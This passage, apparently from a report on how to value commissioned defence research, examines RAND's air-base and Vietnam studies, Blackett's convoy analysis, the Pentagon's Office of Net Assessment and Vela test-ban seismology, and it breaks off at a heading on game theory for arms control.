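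The main early source for the study's influence is Bruce Smith's 1966 book on RAND. Popular accounts, usually citing the Air Force, credit the study with saving about $1 billion in construction costs. Wohlstetter and colleagues claimed no such total in their summary. The sum is believable, given the gap between 15 and 50 per cent, but it seems to compare the new plan with the old one, which the Air Force was already abandoning. If the Air Force would have made the same change two years later without the study, RAND saved it only what it would have spent on the wrong bases in those two years. The Air Force also had some reason to put a high value on expensive advice it had just taken.

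Hounshell accepts that the study probably had a bigger effect on Air Force policy than anything else RAND did before 1962. How much of the change was due to RAND and how much to SAC, whose commander, Curtis LeMay, had firm views about bases and tankers, remains debatable. The Air Force brought its bombers back towards the United States, as RAND advised, but between 1957 and 1965 it also bought more than 700 KC-135 jet tankers, although RAND had wanted refuelling in the air only as a supplement. The newer B-52, in service from 1955, could fly much farther than the B-47, so the advice may simply have become outdated.

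Some of the study's advice soon became outdated. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), written by two of the study's leaders, warned that the protections they had recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. RAND's follow-up in 1956 found that a well-planned Soviet attack could still prevent a sizeable American reply. It proposed some fifty measures costing a total of about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, with less than $60 million to be committed immediately. The 1956 finding doesn't prove that the Air Force had ignored the earlier advice, because the Soviet Union had by then tested much larger bombs. RAND also stood to gain from concluding that the problem needed more work.

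The study's conceptual use is easier to defend. A presidential commission had already said in 1948 that a deterrent must survive an attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND added a better measure, the cost of each bomber that could still fly after an attack rather than of each bomber the Air Force bought. In one example, extra defences at overseas bases raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent, so an official with only the first figure would have refused the defences.

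RAND's method also spread beyond the Air Force. According to *Cost/Effectiveness*, a 1963 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara drew his staff's expertise in such comparisons from RAND. The method's effects are hard to add up because McNamara's staff used it for decisions that Wohlstetter never studied, including some that the Air Force disliked. People also misremembered the study's conclusion. Wohlstetter had called giving up overseas bases "exorbitant", and in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in the same magazine, he had to repeat that he thought them indispensable.

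The study's own cost is missing, but it was probably small. It had four authors, who acknowledged help from about a dozen colleagues, and the main work took around two years. Ten years of full-time analyst work would cost about £2 million at the submarine study's rate of £900 a day. That is very little compared with the cost of even one unnecessary base, so doubts about the study's value have to be about what would have happened without it.

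### Convoys

Wartime research on convoys allows a better estimate of the effect, because the navy had already sailed both small and large convoys many times and kept records. In December 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett became the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research, the study of past operations to improve future ones. According to *May 1943* (2020), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It that quotes an account of the work, after the heavy shipping losses of autumn 1942 his team looked for changes that the navy could make quickly without waiting for more aircraft, including a change in convoy size.

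According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, convoys of fewer than 40 ships had averaged 32 ships over the previous two years and lost 2.5 per cent of them. Larger convoys had averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships lost from each small convoy and 0.6 from each large one, so U-boats had not sunk more ships per convoy when convoys were larger.

Geometry helps to explain this. A convoy of 54 ships at the usual spacing covers about 70 per cent more sea than one of 32, but its edge, which the escorts have to guard, is only about 30 per cent longer. Larger convoys are also harder to find relative to their size. On plausible assumptions about funnel smoke, a submarine could see a convoy of 64 ships from only about twice as far away as a convoy of eight. Splitting the 64 ships into eight convoys would have given it eight chances to find one.

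The comparison of past losses had weaknesses, because nobody had assigned ships to convoys at random, and large convoys might have sailed in better weather or with more escorts. Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, and his team collected more evidence to strengthen the case. According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, he tested his own confidence by asking which size of convoy he would choose for his children if they had to cross to America. He then made the recommendation, which went against the navy's doctrine, and the Admiralty accepted it in the spring of 1943.

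The fifth step gives a clearer answer here than for the air bases. The navy believed that large convoys were more dangerous, and it also had practical reasons to avoid them. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* notes that they were generally slower and strained the ports, so the same ships could in theory carry less cargo. Without the analysis, the Admiralty would probably have kept its limit for some time. The case for additionality is stronger when an organisation takes advice that contradicts what it believed.

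Losses fell sharply in the months that followed, but larger convoys were only part of the reason. The Allies were also bringing in long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar, all of which helped sink U-boats. The gap of 14 ships in every 1,000 is a better guide to what the change achieved, though it could have shrunk if Germany had adapted. Lloyd, MacKay and Price, in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, simulated a tactic that had worried the Royal Navy's own analysts, in which U-boats fire salvoes into a dense convoy from a distance. They found that it would have greatly increased sinkings and might have made large convoys unworkable. The advice was good partly because the Germans, who lacked comparable research, did not find this counter to it.

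The study cost little. Blackett's salary was £1,200 a year, while a Liberty ship, the standard American cargo vessel of the war, cost around $2 million, or some £500,000. Saving one ship would have paid for a large team for years. Few questions about AI and strategy will resemble this one, since a ministry deciding how to deter a rival that has powerful AI won't have two years of past cases to divide into groups.

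### The Viet Cong interviews

From 1964, RAND interviewed prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, to learn why they fought and whether their will was weakening. It eventually conducted about 2,400 interviews. The work began because Pentagon officials sincerely wanted to understand the enemy, and the first interviewers reported a disciplined and committed movement.

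Leon Gouré, who took over the project, drew a more comfortable conclusion, taking the interviews as evidence that bombing and shelling were wearing down the insurgents' morale. *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) covered the second half of 1965. It was written for the office of the assistant secretary of defence for international security and for the Pentagon's research agency, so the findings had a route to senior officials. A BBC article, *Could one man have shortened the Vietnam War?*, connects the project to the bombing of North Vietnam, which the United States hoped would stop the North supporting the insurgents.

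The sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965, about a year before that report appeared, so the report cannot have caused the decision to start. It could still affect whether to continue and do more. Gouré's reading gave officials who had already committed themselves a reason to think that they were winning. President Johnson's government would probably have continued anyway. The study contributed by making doubts easier to dismiss, but how much it contributed is a matter of judgement.

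Konrad Kellen, who followed Gouré on the project at RAND, worked from the same material but thought the enemy would not break. Revisionist History's *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell* quotes an interview in which Kellen told the historian Mai Elliott that he soon found Gouré "extremely partisan" on behalf of South Vietnam. *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists many other reports that drew on the interviews, including F. H. Denton's November 1966 report on how military operations affected Viet Cong attitudes. The Pentagon could have had a second reading by the end of 1966 at very little extra cost.

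Later evidence goes against the claim that bombing would weaken the insurgency. The US military scored the security of South Vietnamese hamlets and was much more likely to bomb those just below a cut-off than otherwise similar hamlets just above it. The Cato Institute's *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, a research summary, reports that the bombing led more people in the bombed places to join Viet Cong military and political activities. This evidence covers the South in later years, so it does not directly test what Gouré wrote about 1965, but it does make his general theory look wrong.

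The interviews cost almost nothing compared with the war, but if the way they were read prolonged the bombing by even a few weeks, the study had a negative value far larger than its price. A wrong study that a minister reads and likes can do much more damage than one that nobody reads. Reviewers seldom allow for this, and usually treat the unread study as the worst possible outcome and score it as money wasted.

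### Why success stories mislead

A ministry that asks an institute for examples of its influence will hear about advice that was taken, such as RAND's on air bases, and not about advice that went nowhere, such as its work on cheap bombers. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff move on and nobody keeps a file on the failures. RAND (1996), a volume marking fifty years of work for the Air Force, recalls "early dramatic successes", and RAND (2021) lists bomber basing among RAND's contributions on air bases. Hounshell complains that even independent historians have followed RAND's lead. Several well-known books tell its story largely through the basing study, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail.

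RAND's report numbers give a rough idea of how much research those books leave out. The dispersal study of June 1952 was number 235 and the follow-up of September 1956 was number 290, which suggests that RAND issued about 55 formal reports in a little over four years. It also produced many more informal ones, since a memorandum from April 1954 was number 1,237. If the base study really saved $1 billion and the other 54 reports saved nothing, the average saving was about $18 million a report. That might still be excellent value, but a ministry deciding whether to fund the next study should expect a saving nearer the average than the best case.

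Accounts of failed research also come from people who were involved in it. Much of what people now repeat about Gouré comes from Kellen, who disagreed with him and turned out to be right, and from Elliott, who had worked on the project. To its credit, RAND published her history of almost 700 pages in 2010, and other scholars examined it that year in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*. But both came more than forty years after the bombing, too late to help anyone decide whether to renew the contract.

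Sponsors also commission studies to support what they already intend to do. RAND's first formal report, in 1946, was a design for an artificial satellite. The Army Air Forces ordered it in a hurry because the Navy was also working on satellites and they did not want to fall behind. RAND produced 324 pages in under a month. The engineering was good, and Hounshell thinks RAND's satellite studies helped the Air Force hold its position in the field, but the Air Force's interest in space came before the report and was the reason for it.

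A client's willingness to keep paying is not a reliable sign that the advice is worth the money. In 1962 the Air Force tried to tighten its terms with RAND, and RAND's president threatened to close the operation. The official who gave way said he did so "with a gun at our head". That suggests the Air Force valued RAND highly, but it may equally suggest that, after sixteen years, the Air Force had too few analysts of its own to manage without RAND. An organisation in that position is poorly placed to judge the advice it is buying.

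A reviewer can correct for some of this by choosing the cases before hearing the stories. The reviewer could draw reports at random from the institute's numbered list, much as FAS drew its sample of grants, and trace each one through the five steps, including those that nobody remembers. Alternatively, the reviewer could list the ministry's ten largest decisions in a period and find out what the officials had read before each one. This second method would reveal any cases in which an outsider's pamphlet or a single intelligence report influenced a decision more than all the commissioned research. It would miss advice written with no particular decision in mind, such as the long-range comparisons of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

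## Judging long-range advice: the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment advised American defence secretaries for more than fifty years, until Pete Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025. A net assessment is a long-range comparison of rival states' military strengths, weaknesses and trends. Most of the office's work was not meant to inform a particular decision, so any value the advice had came mainly from shaping how officials thought.

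### How the office worked

Henry Kissinger and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to set up the office in 1973, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay by Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, came from RAND and led it until 2015, when Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of accepted opinion. They sent their findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other departments could not block or soften them.

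An intelligence agency can tell a defense secretary how many submarines a rival has. A net assessment would also compare those submarines with America's ability to find them, and judge which side was gaining and why.

The best description of how the office worked comes from a secret evaluation by the Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), which released a heavily redacted copy in 2024. The Office of Net Assessment had 14 full-time staff, four of them from the armed services, and a budget of $21.25 million in fiscal 2020. A two-page memorandum for the secretary might take less than a week, while a full net assessment could take six to eight years and look 30 years ahead.

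Contractors produced at least 303 of the 374 reports that the Office of Net Assessment issued between March 2016 and November 2020. The office published a list of 12 research topics and invited anyone to propose a study. Two staff analysts graded each proposal separately, a third also graded those above $1 million, and the research director chose which to fund. The 2018 list included machine intelligence, so the office was already looking for research on the future of AI.

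The office delivered almost all its reports on paper, and Baker decided who received each one. This secrecy suits candid advice because an official can consider an awkward idea without having to defend it in public, but it also leaves outsiders with little evidence of who read what. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, but a report of the same quality might have had no effect under a secretary who had no interest in Marshall's advice.

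### The influence claimed for it

Admirers credit the office with a strategy for competing with the Soviet Union, an early account of how technology was changing war and an early warning about China. Most of the papers behind these claims are secret, so much of the story comes from people who worked for the office or held its contracts. Krepinevich is a former staff member, and the Hudson Institute, which published his essay, won a $648,728 contract from the office after applying in 2021. The claims may still be true, but a reviewer should look for support elsewhere.

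Marshall argued for using "competitive strategies" against the Soviet Union, which meant choosing American weapons partly for the spending they would force on it. A bomber force, for example, would push Soviet leaders to pay for air defences along an enormous border, leaving less money for missiles aimed at the United States. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger adopted the idea under that name, presenting it to Congress in 1986 and setting up a council of senior officials the next year to apply it. This is the best outside evidence of the office's influence, and good evidence of conceptual use, because the office's main reader was repeating its argument in public.

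Weinberger's 1986 statement to Congress is weak evidence that the advice changed what either the United States or the Soviet Union bought. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence since the 1950s, and President Reagan had already revived the B-1 bomber in 1981. Weinberger resigned in late 1987, and the Cold War ended before his council could do much. Marshall may have persuaded people privately long before then, but only papers from the 1970s could show this.

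In the early 1990s the office argued that precise long-range weapons, sensors and computer networks would together change warfare as much as tanks, aircraft and radio had between the world wars. The idea came partly from Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and other Soviet officers, who had written about it a decade earlier, and the office deserves credit for taking them seriously. The 1991 Gulf War showed what guided bombs could do. By the late 1990s official American plans used much the same language, and Rumsfeld later made the "transformation" of the armed forces one of his main aims.

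It is harder to say what the armed services would have bought without the office. The Air Force had its own reason to want satellite-guided bombs, because cloud and smoke had spoiled many laser-guided attacks in 1991. The office's theory fitted only part of Rumsfeld's war in Iraq. American forces defeated the Iraqi army in weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents who used roadside bombs. A reviewer who credits the office's ideas with the quick victory should also ask whether those ideas encouraged Rumsfeld to send too few troops to hold the country.

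Krepinevich writes that in the 1990s, when most officials in Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community, the office's analysts concluded that it intended to build the forces needed to overturn the American-led order. Later events make the analysts look right, but others were worried too. In 1999, three years after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report every year on China's military power. To credit the office with foresight, a reviewer would need dated papers showing that it reached its view before Congress and the intelligence agencies did, or in more specific terms.

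To be useful, a warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. The Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its first priority only in its 2018 defence strategy, about two decades after the analysis that Krepinevich praises. The office may have had a slower influence by training people who later helped to write such strategies, but those people could have reached the same view by watching China expand its navy. The office also paid for work on so many possible dangers that some of its warnings were bound to come true, and nobody outside it has a list of those that did not.

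### Waste, contracts and missing assessments

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, became the office's most persistent critic. In 2019 he asked the inspector general to look at four contracts with Stefan Halper, a professor. The office could not produce evidence that Halper had visited the places or met the people listed in the agreed work. He may have done the work properly, but the office paid for it without being able to verify that.

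In a Senate speech, *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley (2022) compared the office to a slush fund and said it had "no clue what they are paying for". He wanted to give its $20 million to members of the armed forces. His main evidence was an audit less than two weeks old, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022). The auditors sampled 23 of the 92 contracts awarded between fiscal 2016 and the start of fiscal 2021 and found faults in all 23. Staff had wrongly approved invoices worth $9.8 million, and the office could not verify that it had received services worth $4.1 million.

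These findings are less serious than they sound. The auditors faulted $9.1 million of the invoices because the person who approved them lacked the required letter of appointment. A separate Pentagon contracting office was supposed to issue those letters within 14 days but took 278 days on average. The auditors described the people doing the work in the meantime as trained and qualified. But the Office of Net Assessment shares the blame, because even after the letters arrived, the appointed staff passed their authority to colleagues, which the letters forbade.

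The $4.1 million was for two contracts, one for security and one for administrative support at events, so it is not evidence about the research. Among the research contracts, files for five of the 12 awarded before the office wrote new procedures in 2019 lacked support for invoices, but none of the 11 later files did. The auditors checked compliance with contracting rules, so their findings don't show whether the studies were useful.

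The DoD Office of Inspector General's separate evaluation in March 2022 came closer to assessing quality. It examined 127 proposals, of which the office had funded 32. Both analysts had rated one proposal "marginal", a grade that should have ruled it out, but the office paid $360,603 for it. One analyst wrote that he had read another proposal, "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics", five times without finding its purpose. The Hudson Institute held that contract. Baker did not remember either proposal but said he could overrule his analysts on subjects he knew better.

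Baker also pointed out that the office had followed its procedure in 125 of the 127 cases. That overstates its record, because the 127 include rejected proposals, on which no money could have been badly spent. A fairer count is two doubtful awards out of 32. That is not a terrible record for a body whose purpose includes taking chances on odd ideas, and some of the best ideas may look marginal to a reviewer. But the director should give a written reason for overruling reviewers, so that someone can later check whether the director's judgment was good.

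Grassley's most serious charge was that the office had stopped doing its main job. He said its director had admitted in 2018 that it had produced no net assessment since 2007. The evaluators replied that the office did perform net assessments, and that four of the 29 products they had examined were labeled as such. Both statements could be true if the office finished those four after 2018, or if the evaluators counted preliminary versions and the director did not. The length of the work does not easily explain an 11-year gap, since even an eight-year assessment begun in 2007 would have been ready by 2015.

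The evaluators concluded that the office was carrying out its mission, but their test was undemanding. They compared the office's products with its official duties, starting from a list the office had drawn up itself. They interviewed five senior officials who regularly received its reports, and all were generally satisfied. The five did not include the secretary, whose use of the advice mattered most. Baker complained about this too, saying the evaluators should have spoken to the secretary's personal staff and to the four-star officers he met.

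One official described a measurable benefit in his interview. He was about to commission a study of Chinese strategic plans when he learned that the office had already covered the subject, so he used its work instead. The products that the evaluators priced cost between $148,000 and $1.7 million. If the new study would have cost a similar amount, the saving equalled at most about 8 per cent of the office's annual budget. He was lucky to hear of the existing work, because the office had no catalogue that other officials could search. All five interviewees wanted a way to find out what work it had done. Baker refused to build a search tool, saying that he kept senior leaders informed in person.

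He also refused to write down how the office chose, produced and checked its own studies. His chief of staff called net assessment "more art" than science, and Baker doubted that elaborate rules would produce better thinking. They were probably right that such rules would not improve the thinking. But the evaluators mainly wanted analysts to record their sources and methods, which need not limit anyone's imagination. Later readers need that record to judge whether a correct forecast was well founded or just lucky.

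Grassley's criticism of the office's secrecy was better supported. The office had sent the evaluators a list of unclassified titles and marked the whole list secret. Grassley (2025) raised improper classification again in a letter to Hegseth, and asked him to provide every net assessment since 2007 by 21 February.

### The closure and what followed

The office had survived an earlier threat. In October 2013 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, urged Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel not to close it. Their letter, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, praised the office's "critical contributions" to national security. By 2025 its critics had more influence. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Grassley says he recommended closure to Hegseth in January, before Hegseth took office.

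Hegseth's order came on 13 March. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, civilian staff were to move to other Pentagon posts, military staff were to return to their services, and officials were to end all the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities, and Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, also reported the promise to rebuild. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges", although the office was meant to look beyond them. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old one.

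Public accounts differ on what happened next. A list of senior posts that the Pentagon's history office issued in June 2026 (Department of Defense 2026) puts net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". An online encyclopaedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, says that the Pentagon restored the office with a smaller budget. Both could be right if a few analysts resumed the work under a less senior official. The official list is the better evidence, and it gives no sign that the secretary has a director of net assessment again.

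The steering committee that Congress ordered and the Super Intelligence Force now do some of this work for AI, but with much shorter horizons. Neither replaces a few people spending six years on one comparison, although a six-year study of AI might well be out of date before it was finished.

Grassley claimed that the closure would save more than $20 million a year. The true saving must be smaller, because the staff kept their salaries in other posts and a rebuilt office would also cost money. Critics of the closure have also gone beyond the evidence. Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, that the closure could strengthen China's advantage in a future conflict. That would be true only if the office's recent advice was good and defense secretaries were using it, and neither has been established.

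### A cost too small to matter

Defenders of the office often mention how little it cost. Krepinevich calls its $20 million "budget dust", the Pentagon's own slang. The New York Times, quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*, put the cost at $10 million to $20 million a year and the Pentagon's annual budget at $850 billion. The comparison leads to a simple break-even calculation, which shows how large a benefit must be for spending to pay for itself:

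$20 million ÷ $850 billion = 0.0000235, or about 0.0024 per cent

If the office's advice made the rest of the Pentagon's spending 0.0024 per cent more useful, it paid for itself. On a budget of $10 million a year, 0.0012 per cent would be enough. It seems hard to doubt that a dozen clever people could manage that.

But, like the comparison between an enlarged CAISI and one F-35A, the calculation shows only that the office is affordable. The Pentagon's budget could pay for 42,500 offices of this size, and the same argument would justify each of them, though together they would leave no money for ships or soldiers. It would also justify buying the $360,603 study that both analysts rated marginal, which would need to improve defence spending by only 0.00004 per cent to cover its price.

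The required improvement in Pentagon spending, 0.0024 per cent in a given year, is also too small for any accountant to detect, so no evidence could count against the claim. A bad forecast could just as easily cause a loss of the same size.

The office could never have influenced most of the $850 billion, because pay, fuel and repairs have to be funded whatever an analyst thinks about 2050. If long-range advice could affect 1 per cent of the budget, or $8.5 billion a year, the office would have to improve that part by 0.24 per cent, a hundred times the original figure. This is still a modest demand, but the office's defenders would have to say which spending they mean.

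The office's small cost does not support the critics' case either. Closing it saved at most the same 0.0024 per cent, which will not noticeably help the armed forces. The value of the office depends on whether $20 million would do more good spent there than on other analysts, including those at RAND and the intelligence agencies, some of whom might have told the secretary the same things.

The test is more definite over a longer period. If the office cost $20 million a year in today's money from 1973 to 2025, the total was about $1 billion. Its defenders would need to find one or more decisions that its advice improved by at least $1 billion in total, after allowing for other influences. That is quite possible over half a century of Pentagon purchases, and the bomber and precision-weapon decisions are the obvious places to look. The full cost, including officers on loan and readers' time,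 would be somewhat higher.

### Records that would allow a verdict

Much of the evidence for such a search probably exists in government files.

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list of products and recipients since 1973 | Whether warnings came early and reached people able to act | Evaluators had lists of over 500 products since 2007; their published copy is heavily redacted |
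| All net assessments since 2007 | Whether the office was doing its main job | Evaluators found four among the 29 products they examined |
| Secretaries' instructions, replies and notes | Whether the main reader used the advice | General instructions went out in 2015, 2017 and 2019 |
| Funded and rejected proposals, with grades | Whether the director's choices beat his analysts' | The office did not keep every rejected proposal |
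| Full cost of each product | What a useful report cost, including the failures | $148,000 to $1.7 million for some products |
| Hegseth's plan for rebuilding | What the closure saved and what work stopped | The order set a 30-day deadline |

The secretaries' papers matter most, because they could include Rumsfeld's own comments on a report. The main gap in the files will be conversations, because Marshall worked largely through private access to the secretaries. A remark that changed a secretary's mind may not have been written down, so the files would tend to understate his influence. Interviews could fill some of the gap, if the reviewer also spoke to officials who had found the office useless.

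The Pentagon could test the office's foresight by letting cleared historians draw perhaps 30 old assessments at random. They would write down what each predicted, then compare it with the intelligence agencies' estimates from the same year and with what happened. American rules generally call for agencies to review secret records for release after 25 years, so the studies of China from the 1990s are now old enough for review. Publishing a few of them, with their dates, would do more to settle the argument about the office's best-known success than more testimony from former staff.

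## Valuing research for arms control: nuclear testing and AI

The Office of Net Assessment wrote mainly for the defence secretary, who could act on its advice without another government's agreement. At least two governments, usually including a rival, have to act on arms control research, and it may go unused if they never negotiate. But it can also be useful by showing, before anyone signs, that a proposed agreement would fail because cheating would be too easy. This warning can help one government without the rival's cooperation, provided it is correct and arrives in time.

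### How detection changes what states can agree

Suppose two rivals are considering a ban on underground nuclear tests. Their instruments can tell a test from an earthquake only if the explosion is at least as strong as 10,000 tons of TNT (10 kilotons). If they banned all tests, each side could secretly test smaller devices and would worry that the other was doing so. They could instead ban only tests above 10 kilotons. If researchers then improve the instruments enough to recognise a 1-kiloton test, the two sides can also ban tests between 1 and 10 kilotons without trusting each other any more than before.

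Research can also make an agreement harder to reach. If someone finds that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity makes the seismic signal 70 times weaker, a 50-kiloton test would look like one of about 0.7 kilotons and escape notice. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, so the largest test a cheat could hide depends on mining as well as seismology.

Detection can deter a secret weapons programme without being certain. Suppose a government would gain G from the programme and lose L if it were caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that p must be less than G ÷ (G + L). If the loss would be four times the gain, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the programme. Instruments that detect one test in ten would then not deter a programme that needs a single test,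 but they would deter one that needs three, because its risk of being caught would be 27 per cent. A ministry funding detection research should therefore ask how small a violation would matter and how much risk would deter a government from cheating.

### Vela

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in October 1958. That summer, experts from both sides had agreed that a network of about 170 control posts could identify most underground tests down to about 5 kilotons. American tests in the autumn produced weaker signals than expected, which raised the limit to nearer 20 kilotons.

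An American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended more research. In response, the Defense Department started the Vela programme on 2 September 1959 and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) reported that in May 1960 the president announced a major expansion of the seismology programme to support the negotiations.

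| Period | Spending, not adjusted for inflation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 1969 | $202 million | Seismology, including large groups of instruments |
| 1970 to 1987 | $262 million | ARPA's seismic research and new instrument groups |
| Fiscal 1996 | About $12 million | Main research support for universities and some contractors |
| Fiscal 1997 | $98.7 million | Test-ban monitoring research and development at the Pentagon and Energy Department, including $45.1 million for satellites |

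These figures come from the National Research Council. The totals for 1970 to 1987 and for 1997 are sums of its separate entries. The figures before 1997 exclude satellites, and the ARPA figures also exclude the Air Force's daily monitoring.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which the seismologists were working to detect. The two sides could not agree on inspections, since the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. Vela's satellites were more directly useful for this treaty, because they could watch for explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The governments signed the treaty in August and the first satellites were launched in October, although DARPA's *Vela* dates the launch to three days after the signing.

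The seismology later helped in judging whether the Soviet Union was complying with a test limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They had estimated the size of Soviet tests partly from experience in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the seismic signal than the colder rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looked bigger in Kazakhstan. Once seismologists corrected for the difference, the Soviet tests appeared broadly consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

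This was a valuable result, since a false accusation can destroy an agreement just as a real violation can. The research also helped make possible the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton, although the treaty has never come into force. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, a conference notice written for seismologists, credits Pentagon agencies with the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations since Vela began. That may be true, but negotiators reached the 1963 treaty by leaving out underground tests, which seismologists could not yet reliably monitor.

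The funding was erratic. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975, then rose to $18 million in 1982. In the 1990s many leading seismologists chose not to take part in a university programme because its budget was in trouble every year. Support for outside research fell again in fiscal 1997, just after the comprehensive treaty had opened for signature, when monitoring was about to matter most. In 1995 and 1996 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid only $150,000 a year towards the programme that supported this research, less than 2 per cent of the programme's budget. The rest came mostly from the Pentagon and the Energy Department, so the work depended on departments that had many other things to fund.

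Vela also had benefits outside arms control. It paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, initially with 123 stations. Each station marked its records with a calibration pulse, so seismologists could compare measurements from anywhere in the network. According to a National Academies review, nobody had achieved this widely before. In the late 1960s, researchers used the records to show how the sea floor moves along its ridges and sinks beneath the continents, which was some of the best evidence for plate tectonics. The National Academies also listed uses in reducing earthquake damage, understanding where minerals occur, and choosing sites for dams and nuclear power stations.

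How much of this scientific benefit to credit to Vela depends on when a civilian agency would have paid for a similar network. Few civilian seismology budgets were anywhere near as large, so that might have taken a long time. The benefit would still have been a poor reason to approve Vela in 1959, because nobody could have predicted it. But Vela's funders chose to use standard instruments and share the records, which made wider benefits more likely, and other funders can do the same.

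### The muffled test

In early 1959 Albert Latter and other physicists at RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in the middle of a large cavity could reduce the shaking of the surrounding rock by a factor of up to about 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, accepted the theory and presented it to Soviet scientists in Geneva that November. He later wrote that the task embarrassed him, because it implied that the Russians were planning to cheat on an enormous scale.

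The theory was largely right. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device in a salt dome in Mississippi, and in 1966 it set off a much smaller one in the resulting cavity. The signal from the second explosion was about 70 times weaker than that from an ordinary test of the same size. The experiments were part of Vela, so the Pentagon had paid to check an objection to the treaty that its own research was meant to support. The money was well spent, even though the treaty's supporters did not welcome the answer.

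Opponents of a ban, including the physicist Edward Teller, used the finding to argue that no network could ever verify compliance. In February 1960 President Eisenhower offered to ban only underground tests above a seismic strength equivalent to roughly 20 kilotons. The muffling theory and the disappointing measurements of 1958 both contributed to this retreat from a full ban. The Soviet Union did much more damage to the talks in May, when it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Eisenhower would probably have had trouble getting a full ban through the Senate in any case.

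Whether the finding was worth having depends partly on what the Soviet Union would have done under a full ban. If it would have tested in secret, a cheap calculation helped to save the United States from a bad treaty. If it would have complied, the calculation made it harder to stop the underground testing that followed, which included more than 800 American tests. Nobody can settle this now. The finding showed that muffling was possible, but negotiators also needed to know how difficult and expensive it would be to cheat this way. Fully muffling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt takes a cavity about 86 metres across, and the diggers have to get rid of the salt without satellites or informers noticing. Later studies of these practical problems made large secret tests look much less attractive.

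### The choice of zero

By 1995 the remaining dispute in Washington was about very small tests. The Pentagon wanted a treaty that allowed explosions of up to 500 tons, so that it could check whether ageing weapons still worked. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence, examined the question in a study led by the physicist Sidney Drell, with experienced weapon designers taking part. It concluded that the United States could keep high confidence in its existing weapons without such tests, provided it maintained a strong programme of inspection, experiment and repair, and that small tests for only a few years would add little.

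JASON released its conclusions in the first days of August, and on 11 August President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear tests of any yield. This timing is consistent with the study having directly influenced the decision, and the people deciding certainly knew about it. But France had announced its own support for a zero-yield treaty the day before, many states without nuclear weapons were demanding one, and the Energy Department, which sponsored the study, had long been more favourable to a ban than the Pentagon. The study most likely contributed by removing the strongest technical objection. The decision was also expensive, because Clinton promised the laboratories several billion dollars a year to maintain the weapons without testing.

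The seismologists had studied whether the United States could catch a rival testing, while JASON studied what the United States would lose by keeping its own promise not to test. The second question is often easier to study because the evidence is at home. JASON's answer also made gaps in detection easier to accept. Seismometers cannot detect the smallest explosions, but missing them matters less if they teach weapon designers little. Opponents were not convinced, and when the Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, they raised concerns about the reliability of American weapons and the difficulty of catching cheats.

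### Game theory for the arms control agency

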